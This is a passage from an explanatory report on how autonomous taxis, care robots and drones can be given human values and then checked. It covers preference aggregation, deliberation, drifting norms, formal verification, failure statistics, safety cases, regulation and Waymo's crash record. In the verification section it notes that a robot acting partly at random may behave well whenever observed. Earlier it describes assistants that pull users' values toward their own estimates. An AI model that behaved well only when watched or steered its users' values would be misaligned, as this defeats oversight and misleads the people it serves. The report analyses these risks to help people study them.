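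This requires comparing strength of feeling between people. Abia and colleagues point to work by the economist Amartya Sen that extends Arrow's framework in this direction. But the learned weights are a doubtful measure of strength of feeling, because the model assumes the same random variation for everyone. Someone who answers consistently therefore gets larger weights, and more influence on the average, than someone who is torn but may care just as much.

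According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), similar limits apply to democratic methods of setting an AI system's goals, and some researchers avoid these limits by letting different stakeholders set their own goals. This works well for chatbots, which can give two users different answers, but an autonomous vehicle's passenger and a nearby cyclist are both affected by the same manoeuvre.

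### Local and personal settings

Societies can avoid a single worldwide answer by agreeing on a core set of rules and letting each place decide the rest, as local rulebooks do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours this approach, with many sources of authority over AI instead of one system that tries to represent everyone.

People in the same place also disagree about values. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for several agreements at once. Each person's software agent starts from that person's value system and has a limit on how far it will concede. Agents move towards others with similar views, are pulled back towards their own starting points, and break off contact when a difference exceeds either side's limit. Each remaining group shares a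 value system.

The researchers applied this to 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in one Dutch municipality. Setting the limit at the median distance between participants produced eight groups. One group ranked becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy first, and another ranked it last. A stricter limit produced 45 groups, many with a single member. People were closer to their group's values than to a single compromise, but that is almost inevitable with smaller groups. The researchers also set the limits from the data rather than asking participants how far they would concede.

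A municipality can use such groups to see who will be unhappy, and perhaps adopt different policies in different districts. It can't set a different policy for each household, because a shared street or power grid needs one rule. The case for letting a local council choose that rule is that residents can vote the council out if it chooses badly. This works only if the core protects whoever loses the local vote. For example, the core should set how much space a car leaves a cyclist, while a council could decide whether the car may cross the line into an empty lane to leave that space.

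Users could also adjust the machine themselves. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a system "steerable" if people can direct it towards particular values, and suggests this may suit agents that serve individual users. For cars, the buyers' dilemma is a powerful objection, because Bonnefon and colleagues expect that few people would ride in casualty-minimising cars if cars that put their passengers first were also on sale. They also ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for the harm it causes.

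Manufacturers could answer much of this by offering only settings whose drawbacks fall mainly on the user. A passenger could ask the taxi to leave cyclists more room than the law requires, but not less. Personal settings make more sense in a home. The user of the care robot ALMI could reasonably choose how long it waits after she refuses help, because she bears most of the risk. She should not be able to switch off its response to a smoke alarm if she has neighbours.

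### Deliberation and negotiation

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that averaging people's views hides legitimate differences, and mentions deliberation as one way to combine competing views. In a citizens' assembly, for example, people hear each other's reasons before they decide. A passenger who wanted the car to wait behind cyclists might change their mind after learning that cyclists find a car behind them more stressful than one that passes with plenty of room.

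Assemblies can also go wrong. Abia and colleagues list pressure to conform, dominant speakers and groups that talk themselves into more extreme positions. A second assembly with the same task may reach a different answer. The people who attend may not resemble those who don't. Paris's participatory budget, which lets residents vote on how to spend public money, is considered a success, yet about 6.5% of the population took part in 2023.

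Organisers can draw an assembly's members by lot and compare its conclusions with a representative survey. Where the two differ, a regulator can see which conclusions need explaining. The assembly may still be right, since its members have heard arguments that the public hasn't. Deliberation is too slow to use for every setting in a car. It seems best suited to the few choices that can't be made with a formula, such as the value of p or the maximum acceptable risk.

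Machines could instead negotiate while they operate. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) separates "hard" ethics, meaning the limits set by law and safety, from "soft" ethics, meaning the acceptable choices within those limits. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must follow aviation rules, but how often it flies within them is negotiable. More flights give better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on nearby residents, and the right balance may change with season and place. The drone's operator, conservation agencies and residents would negotiate that balance as conditions change. Designers would specify how the drone collects preferences, detects conflicts and records its decisions, but not the balance itself.

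Autili and colleagues propose a research agenda rather than a working system. They ask how to include people who are affected by a negotiation but take no part in it, which is probably the hardest problem. A walker under a drone's flight path may not know that a negotiation exists, and wildlife needs someone to represent it. If the operator has better negotiating software than the village, it may get more of what it wants for that reason alone. Representatives and a public record would help. Drone flights can also be planned hours ahead, which leaves time for objections, but there is no such time when a taxi comes up behind a cyclist.

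### When values change

Any agreement can become outdated. Someone who objects to a camera in her bedroom may want one after a fall, and a town may stop tolerating close passes by vehicles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what happens when machines both learn people's values and influence them. The model describes personal AI assistants rather than robots.

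It tracks a user's values V, the assistant's estimate of them M, and the values E that best suit current social conditions. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values. The user is pulled towards E by experience, with strength w, and towards M by the assistant, with strength α. (The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.) If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by

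lag = (α + λ) / (λw) · v

The paper's default settings are w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and v = 0.002 matches its default speed of change:

| Assistant | Lag |
|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0) | 0.04 |
| Default influence (α = 0.1) | 0.08 |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5) | 0.24 |
| Default influence, but learns five times as fast (λ = 0.5) | 0.048 |

An assistant that faithfully reflects its user's past values therefore doubles the lag at the default settings. The user may not notice, because the gap between the user and the assistant is only v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the influence is. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which people keep using the assistant because it agrees with them, while both fall behind.

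Institutions can also fall behind. If users' values change more slowly, institutions that partly follow those values change more slowly too, which gives users less reason to change. The paper calls this double stagnation. It also finds that a fixed constitution written by a developer can pull different subcultures towards the same values.

Adaptive alignment, the proposed remedy, weakens the assistant's influence when the user is far from E and lets the assistant learn faster. In the simulations, this frees users after a sudden change. But it requires measuring E, and nobody has an instrument for that. The model also assumes that moving towards E is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, which an anchor in the past might protect against.

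Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, examine how a society's norms relate to its members' values. The two are in equilibrium when people can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time. Newcomers, new technology and changes of mind all disturb this equilibrium. Organisations can restore it by revising norms, and individuals by reflecting on their values.

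California's rule against crossing a double yellow line seems to need revision, since many drivers probably cross the line to give cyclists room and police rarely object. But widespread violations alone don't show that a rule should change, because people also break good rules when it suits them. Ajmeri and colleagues say researchers still need measures that distinguish people who accept a norm from people who only fear punishment, and ways to find the tipping points at which changing values force a new norm or a norm changes people's values. They also note that near-equilibrium can be enough and that some disobedience may be desirable.

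Balance is not a sufficient goal, however. A taxi company could reach it by getting cyclists used to close passes.

### Following change without causing it

Operators could test whether people have changed or are only reacting to driverless taxis by keeping some streets free of the taxis for a while and comparing behaviour there with behaviour on other streets. If passing distances shrink only where the taxis drive, the taxis are a likely cause.

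Small updates can also add up. Suppose a fleet reduces the room it leaves cyclists by 1 centimetre a month to match surrounding traffic. After three years the cars pass 36 centimetres closer, more than a third of the three feet that many US states require. Engineers who compare each version only with the previous one would miss this. They should also compare it with the version that people originally approved, and set a minimum passing distance that no update can reduce.

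The safest arrangement is for the machine to collect evidence of change and for people to decide what to do about it. A taxi could record where it waits behind cyclists, where other drivers pass and where anyone complains. Regulators could then ask cyclists and residents whether they want a new rule, and set a review date for any rule they adopt. This is slower than automatic learning, and the cars will sometimes follow a rule most people no longer believe in. For a painted line, that delay adds a few seconds to each trip, which seems acceptable in return for knowing who changed the rule.

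## How can anyone check that a deployed machine respects the values it was given?

A city that agrees on a rule for its self-driving taxis also needs to know whether they follow it. Testers can question a machine about its values, engineers can prove properties of its decisions, statisticians can count its failures, and investigators can go through its records. Checking the rules for contradictions doesn't show whether a machine follows them, and neither do benchmarks such as ASIMOV and RobotValues, which score a model's answers rather than a working machine.

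### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short set of questions that would show whether a robot shares a person's values. They treat values as a reward function and call a robot aligned if everything it does is optimal under the person's reward function. The basic version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot both know, and that the robot always maximises its own reward.

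Consider a taxi with only two features. It counts a penalty of p for each second of delay and q for each crossing of a solid line, and picks the option with the lower total. The person setting the test has two preferences:

- They would rather wait 10 seconds than cross the line, so q must be more than 10p.
- They would rather cross the line than wait 40 seconds, so q must be less than 40p.

On a graph with p along the bottom and q up the side, each preference draws a straight line through the origin and rules out all the weights on one side of it. Together they leave a wedge, and a taxi passes if its weights lie inside:

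| Taxi's weights (p, q) | Prefers a 10-second wait to crossing | Prefers crossing to a 40-second wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 17 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| 2, 50 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| 1, 5 | No | Yes | Fail |
| 1, 60 | Yes | No | Fail |
| 0, 0 | Indifferent | Indifferent | Fail |

The tester doesn't need to see the weights, because the taxi's answers to the two questions show which side of each line it is on. The last taxi has no preference between outcomes, so it might choose correctly by luck. Brown and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a definite preference.

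If every wait on the taxi's routes lasts either 10 or 40 seconds, these two questions are enough. But on a road where the wait is 20 seconds, the two taxis that passed would behave differently. The first would cross the line, because its penalty is 17 for crossing and 20 for waiting. The second would wait, because its penalty is 50 for crossing and 40 for waiting.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify a robot, within a chosen tolerance, across every environment with the same situations and reward function, however many situations there are. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features. But the robot must be rational, and the tester must know their own reward function exactly and be able to build any test world.

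The proof uses two such worlds. In nearly every situation, the robot can either stay there permanently or gamble. The gamble leads to the best possible situation with probability α and otherwise to the worst. Suppose the tester scores the worst situation at 0, the best at 1 and following a cyclist at 0.7, with a tolerance of 0.05. In one world α is 0.65, so an aligned robot stays behind the cyclist. In the other α is 0.75, so an aligned robot gambles. A robot that makes both choices must itself give following a cyclist a score between 0.65 and 0.75.

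Checking a robot with two queries is harder than it sounds, because each query asks for the robot's complete policy. A robot with 10,000 possible situations would have to output about 20,000 choices. Nobody can build a street where chance decides whether a taxi reaches its destination or crashes fatally, so the test would have to run in simulation, with a planner that treats the simulated world as real.

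Watching a robot act is an even weaker test. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who knows nothing about how a robot works cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observed actions. A robot that acts partly at random may behave well whenever someone is looking. For example, a taxi that passes one cyclist in 100 too closely has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row at a safe distance.

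In a driving simulator, researchers built tests from preferences between pairs of trajectories. When a program with a known reward function stood in for the person, the best tests classified every set of reward weights correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons the program had answered. In a small pilot using people's answers, accuracy was 72%, which would be too low for a licensing test. People answer less consistently than a formula does, and they may care about things that the reward function's features don't measure.

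### Proving what a machine will decide

In model checking, a program checks whether a given property holds in every state that a system can reach, rather than in a sample of them. The method suits software with explicit reasoning, such as a "belief-desire-intention" agent, which stores its information about the world, its goals and the actions it has selected. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving a machine's high-level decisions to such software so that engineers can verify them.

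Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how they and two colleagues did this in 2016 for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's software had four principles, from most to least important: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. It favoured the plan that broke the fewest and least serious of these. Four landing sites were possible:

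| Landing site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property |
| Field with people in it | People |

The model checker went through every combination of available sites, so its result is stronger than a set of test flights could give. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it had no empty field. The result covers only the four sites and the principles attached to them. The road and the power lines endanger only property, so the order of principles doesn't rank one above the other, though the researchers note that the field with power lines might also contain other aircraft.

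In earlier proofs of this kind, engineers checked a model of the software, which might differ from the software itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a checker that examines the same code the agent will run. It does this before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

Engineers can check compliance with SLEEC rules in a similar way. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design for the care robot ALMI in which engineers have mistakenly made the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker compares a model of this design with rule R3, which requires a call for help within four minutes of a fall if the user agrees. It finds a violation and prints the sequence of events that leads to it:

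1. The robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when it detects the user on the floor.
2. Three minutes pass before it abandons the ingredients.
3. Two more minutes pass before the user agrees to a call and the robot makes it.

The call comes after five minutes, which is one minute too late. The sequence is more useful than a bare "fail" because it shows engineers which task caused the delay. Once a model passes, other tools can translate it into code for the robot.

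But rule R3 applies only after the robot detects a fall. If its camera misses 2 falls in 100, the robot can satisfy the rule and still leave those two people on the floor. Proofs about belief-desire-intention agents have the same limit, because many of the properties they prove are about what the agent believes. For example, an aircraft that never lands where it believes there are people can still land on people it hasn't detected.

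Neural networks usually interpret the data from cameras and lidar, and nobody can list every scene that might occur on a street. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that demonstrations of ethical reasoning mostly avoided this difficulty by using either very simple ways of interpreting the surroundings or an "oracle" that supplied the facts in a convenient form.

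A proof about a robot's software can fall far short of a guarantee about the physical robot. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a small robot that tried to stop two "humans" from falling into a hole. They rebuilt its decision software for a grid of 25 squares, because the program that checks the software can only handle a finite number of states. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a clear path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen in. They couldn't prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person.

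On the grid, one of the two people never fell into the hole. The researchers call this an artefact of how the robot moved. The robot couldn't detect danger until the people had taken a step, and by then its own first move had always taken it to the same far corner, with the hole between it and the other person. The researchers say the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. The robot on the grid could also cross any distance in one move if the way was clear, so it never ran out of time by changing course halfway, as the physical robot often did.

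### Counting failures

Proof can't cover a learned perception system, so its makers have to estimate how often it fails. Suppose a machine has a probability p of failing on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the machine needs a clean record so long that a machine with rate p would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

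(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports an estimate from a RAND study that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. RAND used American figures for 2013, when people drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 of them died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is three times the average distance driven per death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to cover it, while 3,000 cars would need about five months.

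The rarer the failure, the longer the record has to be:

| Claim | Driving needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (the 2013 rate) | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than one failure per 100 million hours (Sifakis's target for safety-critical tasks) | 300 million hours |

At 25 mph, 300 million hours of driving is 7.5 billion miles. Even 3,000 cars driving nonstop would together take over 11 years to cover that distance.

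These are minimum figures, because a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, using the same formula extended to one failure. Measuring an improvement also takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND to confirm a 20% improvement in the death rate, and 30 billion from Mobileye for a 99.9% improvement. It criticises both for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when the number of crashes is small.

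The rule of three also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Robotaxi companies update their software and move into new cities, so strictly speaking part of the count restarts each time. Simulated miles don't solve this unless somebody shows how they correspond to real ones. Sifakis considers the number of simulated miles worthless as a criterion without evidence that the simulation covers the necessary variety of roads, traffic and weather.

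Engineers need fewer miles of driving to show that a car is safe if they also count evidence from before it was on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that this is more realistic than RAND's approach, because nobody would put a vehicle on the road without abundant precautions. Suppose that, after design and testing, engineers are 90% sure that a car will cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes it 5. If the fleet then drives 50 million miles without a death, the probability of the fault falls from 10% to about 1%. This takes far fewer miles than RAND's 275 million, but the result depends on the initial 90%, which comes from the people who built the car.

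### Failures that nobody reports

The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have been observed, works only if somebody notices every failure. Road deaths are nearly always recorded, but there may be no record when a driverless taxi frightens a cyclist or a care robot films a visitor who didn't want to be filmed.

To show that fewer than one pass in 10,000 frightens the cyclist, a company needs 30,000 passes in a row without frightening one. If it relies on complaints, and only one frightened cyclist in 100 complains, it needs 3 million passes without a complaint. It also has to measure what share of frightened cyclists complain, which means finding the ones who didn't.

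Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. Sifakis separates systems whose correct output a formula can define from those whose output needs interpretation. A formula can define the correct distance between a car and a bicycle, but judging whether the car was courteous requires interpretation. Two cyclists can disagree about the same pass, so the failure rate for courtesy depends on whom the company asks.

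Discourteous driving is easier to measure than deaths because it is probably much more common. A panel of cyclists could watch video of 300 randomly chosen passes by a company's cars. If they objected to none, the company could say with 95% confidence that they would object to fewer than 1% of all its cars' passes. Privacy is harder to check by sampling, because a care robot may behave exactly as before after someone copies its recordings, and a single breach can expose every household that uses the same service.

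### Recorders, audits and safety arguments

When a failure comes to light, investigators need to know what the machine detected and why it acted as it did. Ordinary event data recorders store a car's speed, braking and similar measurements from just before a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens this recording from 5 seconds to 20. For cars with automated lane keeping, a United Nations regulation also requires a log of when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over.

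Such records help to establish who or what was driving, but they are much less useful for checking values. A recorder that saves its data after a collision keeps nothing when a taxi passes 30 centimetres from a cyclist and drives on. The records also leave out the options that the machine rejected. In their 2018 paper, Dennis and Fisher mention the "ethical black box", which Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 and which would let investigators reconstruct a robot's decision after something goes wrong. For the taxi behind the cyclist, the box would need to store at least the bicycle's estimated position, the paths the car considered and the penalty given to each. Torc's truck controller already logs how far it breaks each rule. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering has no list of candidate paths to store.

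Better records also reduce privacy. A taxi that keeps video of every pass also films people on the pavement, and a care robot has to record the moments its user most wants private in order to document that it protected the user's privacy. Deleting records quickly helps, as does storing distances and decisions instead of pictures where those are enough.

An assurance case, or safety case, combines the different kinds of evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim about the machine, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. UL 4600, one of the standards for automated vehicles, asks companies for such a case. For the claim "our taxis leave cyclists at least four feet", it might look like this:

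| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four feet is enough for cyclists | Traffic law, interviews with cyclists | Nobody asked about wet or windy roads |
| The planner never chooses a path within four feet of a detected cyclist | Model checking | The cyclist moves after the planner has chosen |
| The sensors detect cyclists and locate them to within 10 centimetres | Tests on recorded traffic | The recordings contain few cargo bikes |
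| The company finds and corrects close passes | Logs and complaints | Most cyclists don't complain |

Writing the argument out exposes gaps between the claims. If the sensors can be wrong by 10 centimetres, a planner that aims for exactly four feet will sometimes leave less, so the second claim has to include a margin. It also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

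The company usually writes this argument itself, and it has an incentive to find its own evidence convincing. An independent auditor can help, but only with access to the underlying records. The auditor should choose which journeys to examine, preferably at random, because a company that chooses them can pass by supplying a few hundred good ones. The auditor should also start with the first row of the table, because it is the only one about what cyclists want and engineers are probably the least qualified people to fill it in.

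### The house that would not evacuate

A machine can pass every check against its specification and still violate the value the specification was meant to express. Dennis and Fisher found such a case in a smart home they had programmed to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

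The designers gave people's safety a value of +10. They gave having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. They then considered a fire at night:

1. The house has to turn on the lights so that people can see.
2. People have to see to get out.
3. Getting out makes them safe.

The principle forbids turning on the lights, because they are a bad consequence and also the means by which people reach safety. Nobody can leave without them, so the principle rules out evacuating even though the total of +9 favours it.

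The software followed its specification, so verification would have found nothing wrong. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the model, since each line looks like common sense. Even its designers couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights, which would take it out of the chain that leads to safety. The printed version has another fault that they don't mention. It lists the lights being on as an *intended* consequence, and the principle also forbids intending anything bad.

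Dennis and Fisher propose checking specific scenarios as well as the reasoning. For example, people don't need to know any theology to say that a house should be evacuated if there is a fire, day or night. A model checker can test that requirement against every combination of circumstances in the model. This works well when people agree about the scenario, but somebody has to think of it first. The driving test for values has the same limitation. If neither the tester's features nor the taxi's include the stress of having a car close behind, a taxi that tailgates can answer every question correctly.

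### Does the machine have to understand the rule?

Sifakis believes that tests of behaviour miss an agent's more basic cognitive properties, which depend on what it knows and how it makes decisions. Only behavioural properties, such as avoiding collisions, are visible from outside. If a car runs a red light, an observer can't tell whether it didn't know the rule or gave something else priority. A car that appears to make an ethical choice in a trolley problem may have chosen at random, unaware that it had an alternative.

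Sifakis argues that passing the ordinary driving test should not qualify an AI system to drive. Examiners assume that a human candidate has a mental model of the world, understands the rules, is aware of other drivers' intentions and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances. A machine can pass the same test without any of this. People are also answerable for what they do, and fear of punishment helps keep them within the rules, whereas a machine can't suffer from being punished. On this view, checking whether a machine respects norms requires access to its knowledge and reasoning, which current AI systems don't provide.

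Society judges human drivers largely by their behaviour too. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour. Once the learner has passed, the police see offences and insurers see claims, but nobody checks whether the driver understands why a cyclist needs space. Courts do ask about intention after a serious crash, but they mostly infer it from what the driver did. There is far more evidence about a self-driving taxi that has safely passed a million cyclists than about any person taking a driving test.

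Sifakis's best response is that test results generalise less well for machines than for people. A person who can handle a busy junction can nearly always handle a quiet one, so examiners can learn a lot from a short test. Sifakis cites simulations in which AI driving systems coped with a difficult situation but failed an easier version of it. If machines do fail this way, examiners need to test them in many more situations, including easy ones, and should trust the results less in conditions they haven't tested. This is a good reason not to give machines the human test, but examiners could still judge them by their behaviour.

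If behaviour can't show whether a machine understands a norm, Sifakis needs other evidence for his claim that such a system has none of a human driver's understanding. It matters more to the cyclist that the taxi leaves enough room than that it understands why. A regulator can punish the company by fining it or withdrawing its permit, and the company can change the software in every car.

Why an autonomous taxi keeps its distance from a cyclist matters because it affects what the taxi does when conditions change. One taxi may hang back because it has correctly identified a bicycle and gives cyclists extra room. Another may hang back because it has misclassified the bicycle as a slow motorcycle, which it isn't allowed to overtake on that road. The two behave identically until they reach a road where overtaking motorcycles is legal. A log of how each taxi classified the bicycle would reveal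 the difference, which no number of safe trips on the first road would show.

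## What do the law and the record of driverless cars show?

Governments have let driverless cars onto public roads without any way to check whether the software understands a norm. They have settled some value questions through ethics codes, statutes and safety standards, and others only after people objected to what the cars did.

### Germany forbids choosing between people

Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, to write what the minister called the world's first ethical guidelines for automated driving. This group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), produced 20 rules. Under these rules, a government may license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable crash, the rules prohibit "any distinction based on personal features", such as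 age or gender. Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

That last clause protects bystanders. A car may not swerve into a pedestrian on the pavement to save its passenger, because the passenger helps to create the risk and the pedestrian doesn't. Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed American buyers, who wanted nearly the opposite for their own cars.

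The code was only advice, but in 2021 Germany put part of it into its road traffic law. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight them by personal characteristics. The clause doesn't mention the number of people at risk, so it leaves open whether a car may hit one person to save two. A separate ordinance, *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), sets out how companies get such cars approved. Germany amended it in May 2026.

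The ban covers only choices between lives, which hardly ever arise. A car can still take extra care around children and older people, for example by slowing down when it recognises a child, without ranking them against anyone else.

Another clause of the same law will affect far more journeys. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. A taxi whose lane is blocked by a van would have to stop and propose crossing the solid line, but a taxi behind a slow cyclist can continue legally, so it would have to stay behind the cyclist.

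In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations, which are also not binding. The group wanted cars to adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, rather than the reverse. It preferred to handle dilemmas by sharing risk fairly in ordinary driving, as the Munich planner tries to do. It also asked governments to consider when a car should be allowed to break a traffic rule for safety, a decision the German law leaves to the supervisor.

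### A "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and chose not to require a higher level of safety than that of careful and competent drivers. The consultation on the draft ran until September, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

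A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beyond that, the department found no clear definition, and people in its six public workshops thought the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The draft therefore describes how cars should behave. They should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, respond to the emergency services and be considerate around vulnerable road users. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete model for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

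Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, some local crash records are unreliable, and collisions are counted only once a vehicle is on the road. These are good reasons, given how many miles of driving it takes to support such a claim. But a company can't clearly fail a test of being "considerate". The department also reasons that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, they will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That may not follow because, as Sifakis warns, a machine can handle the situations in a test and still fail in an easier one.

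Under the draft, a safety assessment that relies on human data should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in comparable places. Software that learns from recordings can't determine for itself which drivers should set the standard. The draft doesn't rank the ten principles.

The United Nations has adopted nearly the same standard. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must submit a safety case, run a safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform in service. The British government expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027. The regulation mostly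 covers how companies should argue that a car is safe, while each country's traffic law still determines what the car should do behind a cyclist.

### American regulators investigate afterwards

The United States doesn't take part in the UN's approval system, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal agency NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, investigates suspected defects and can push for a recall. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a parallel UN text that offers countries outside the approval system, including the US, a framework based on safety cases.

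A January 2026 investigation shows how value questions enter this process. NHTSA (2026) opened it after a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA asked whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison concerns how fast the car reacted once the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph.

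States decide whether driverless cars may operate. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* summarises the state's rules of April 2026, which let police cite a company when its car commits a moving violation. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping count of the citations may be enough to motivate one.

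### The crash record

Waymo publishes the largest set of results. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
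| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

The first row means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

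*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that safety advocates have called the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The analysis covers only surface streets, not the freeways that California ordered Waymo to leave in November. It also can't adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" for serious injury. There are only about three confirmed cases, so a few missing ones could double the rate, but the reduction would still be around 90%.

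Even 271 million miles falls just short of RAND's minimum for a firm conclusion about deaths.

The benefit also varies by city and type of crash. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers in San Francisco have such a high injury crash rate. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

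Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports. The Department for Transport cites a study covering 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Waymo supplied the data for this study too.

None of these objections comes close to explaining a difference this large, so it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people than ordinary drivers do on the same streets. But the British standard is higher than ordinary driving. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted people, whom the draft principles would exclude, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers. The results also cover only one company, so they don't show how safe a competitor with different sensors and software would be.

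### Passing a stopped school bus

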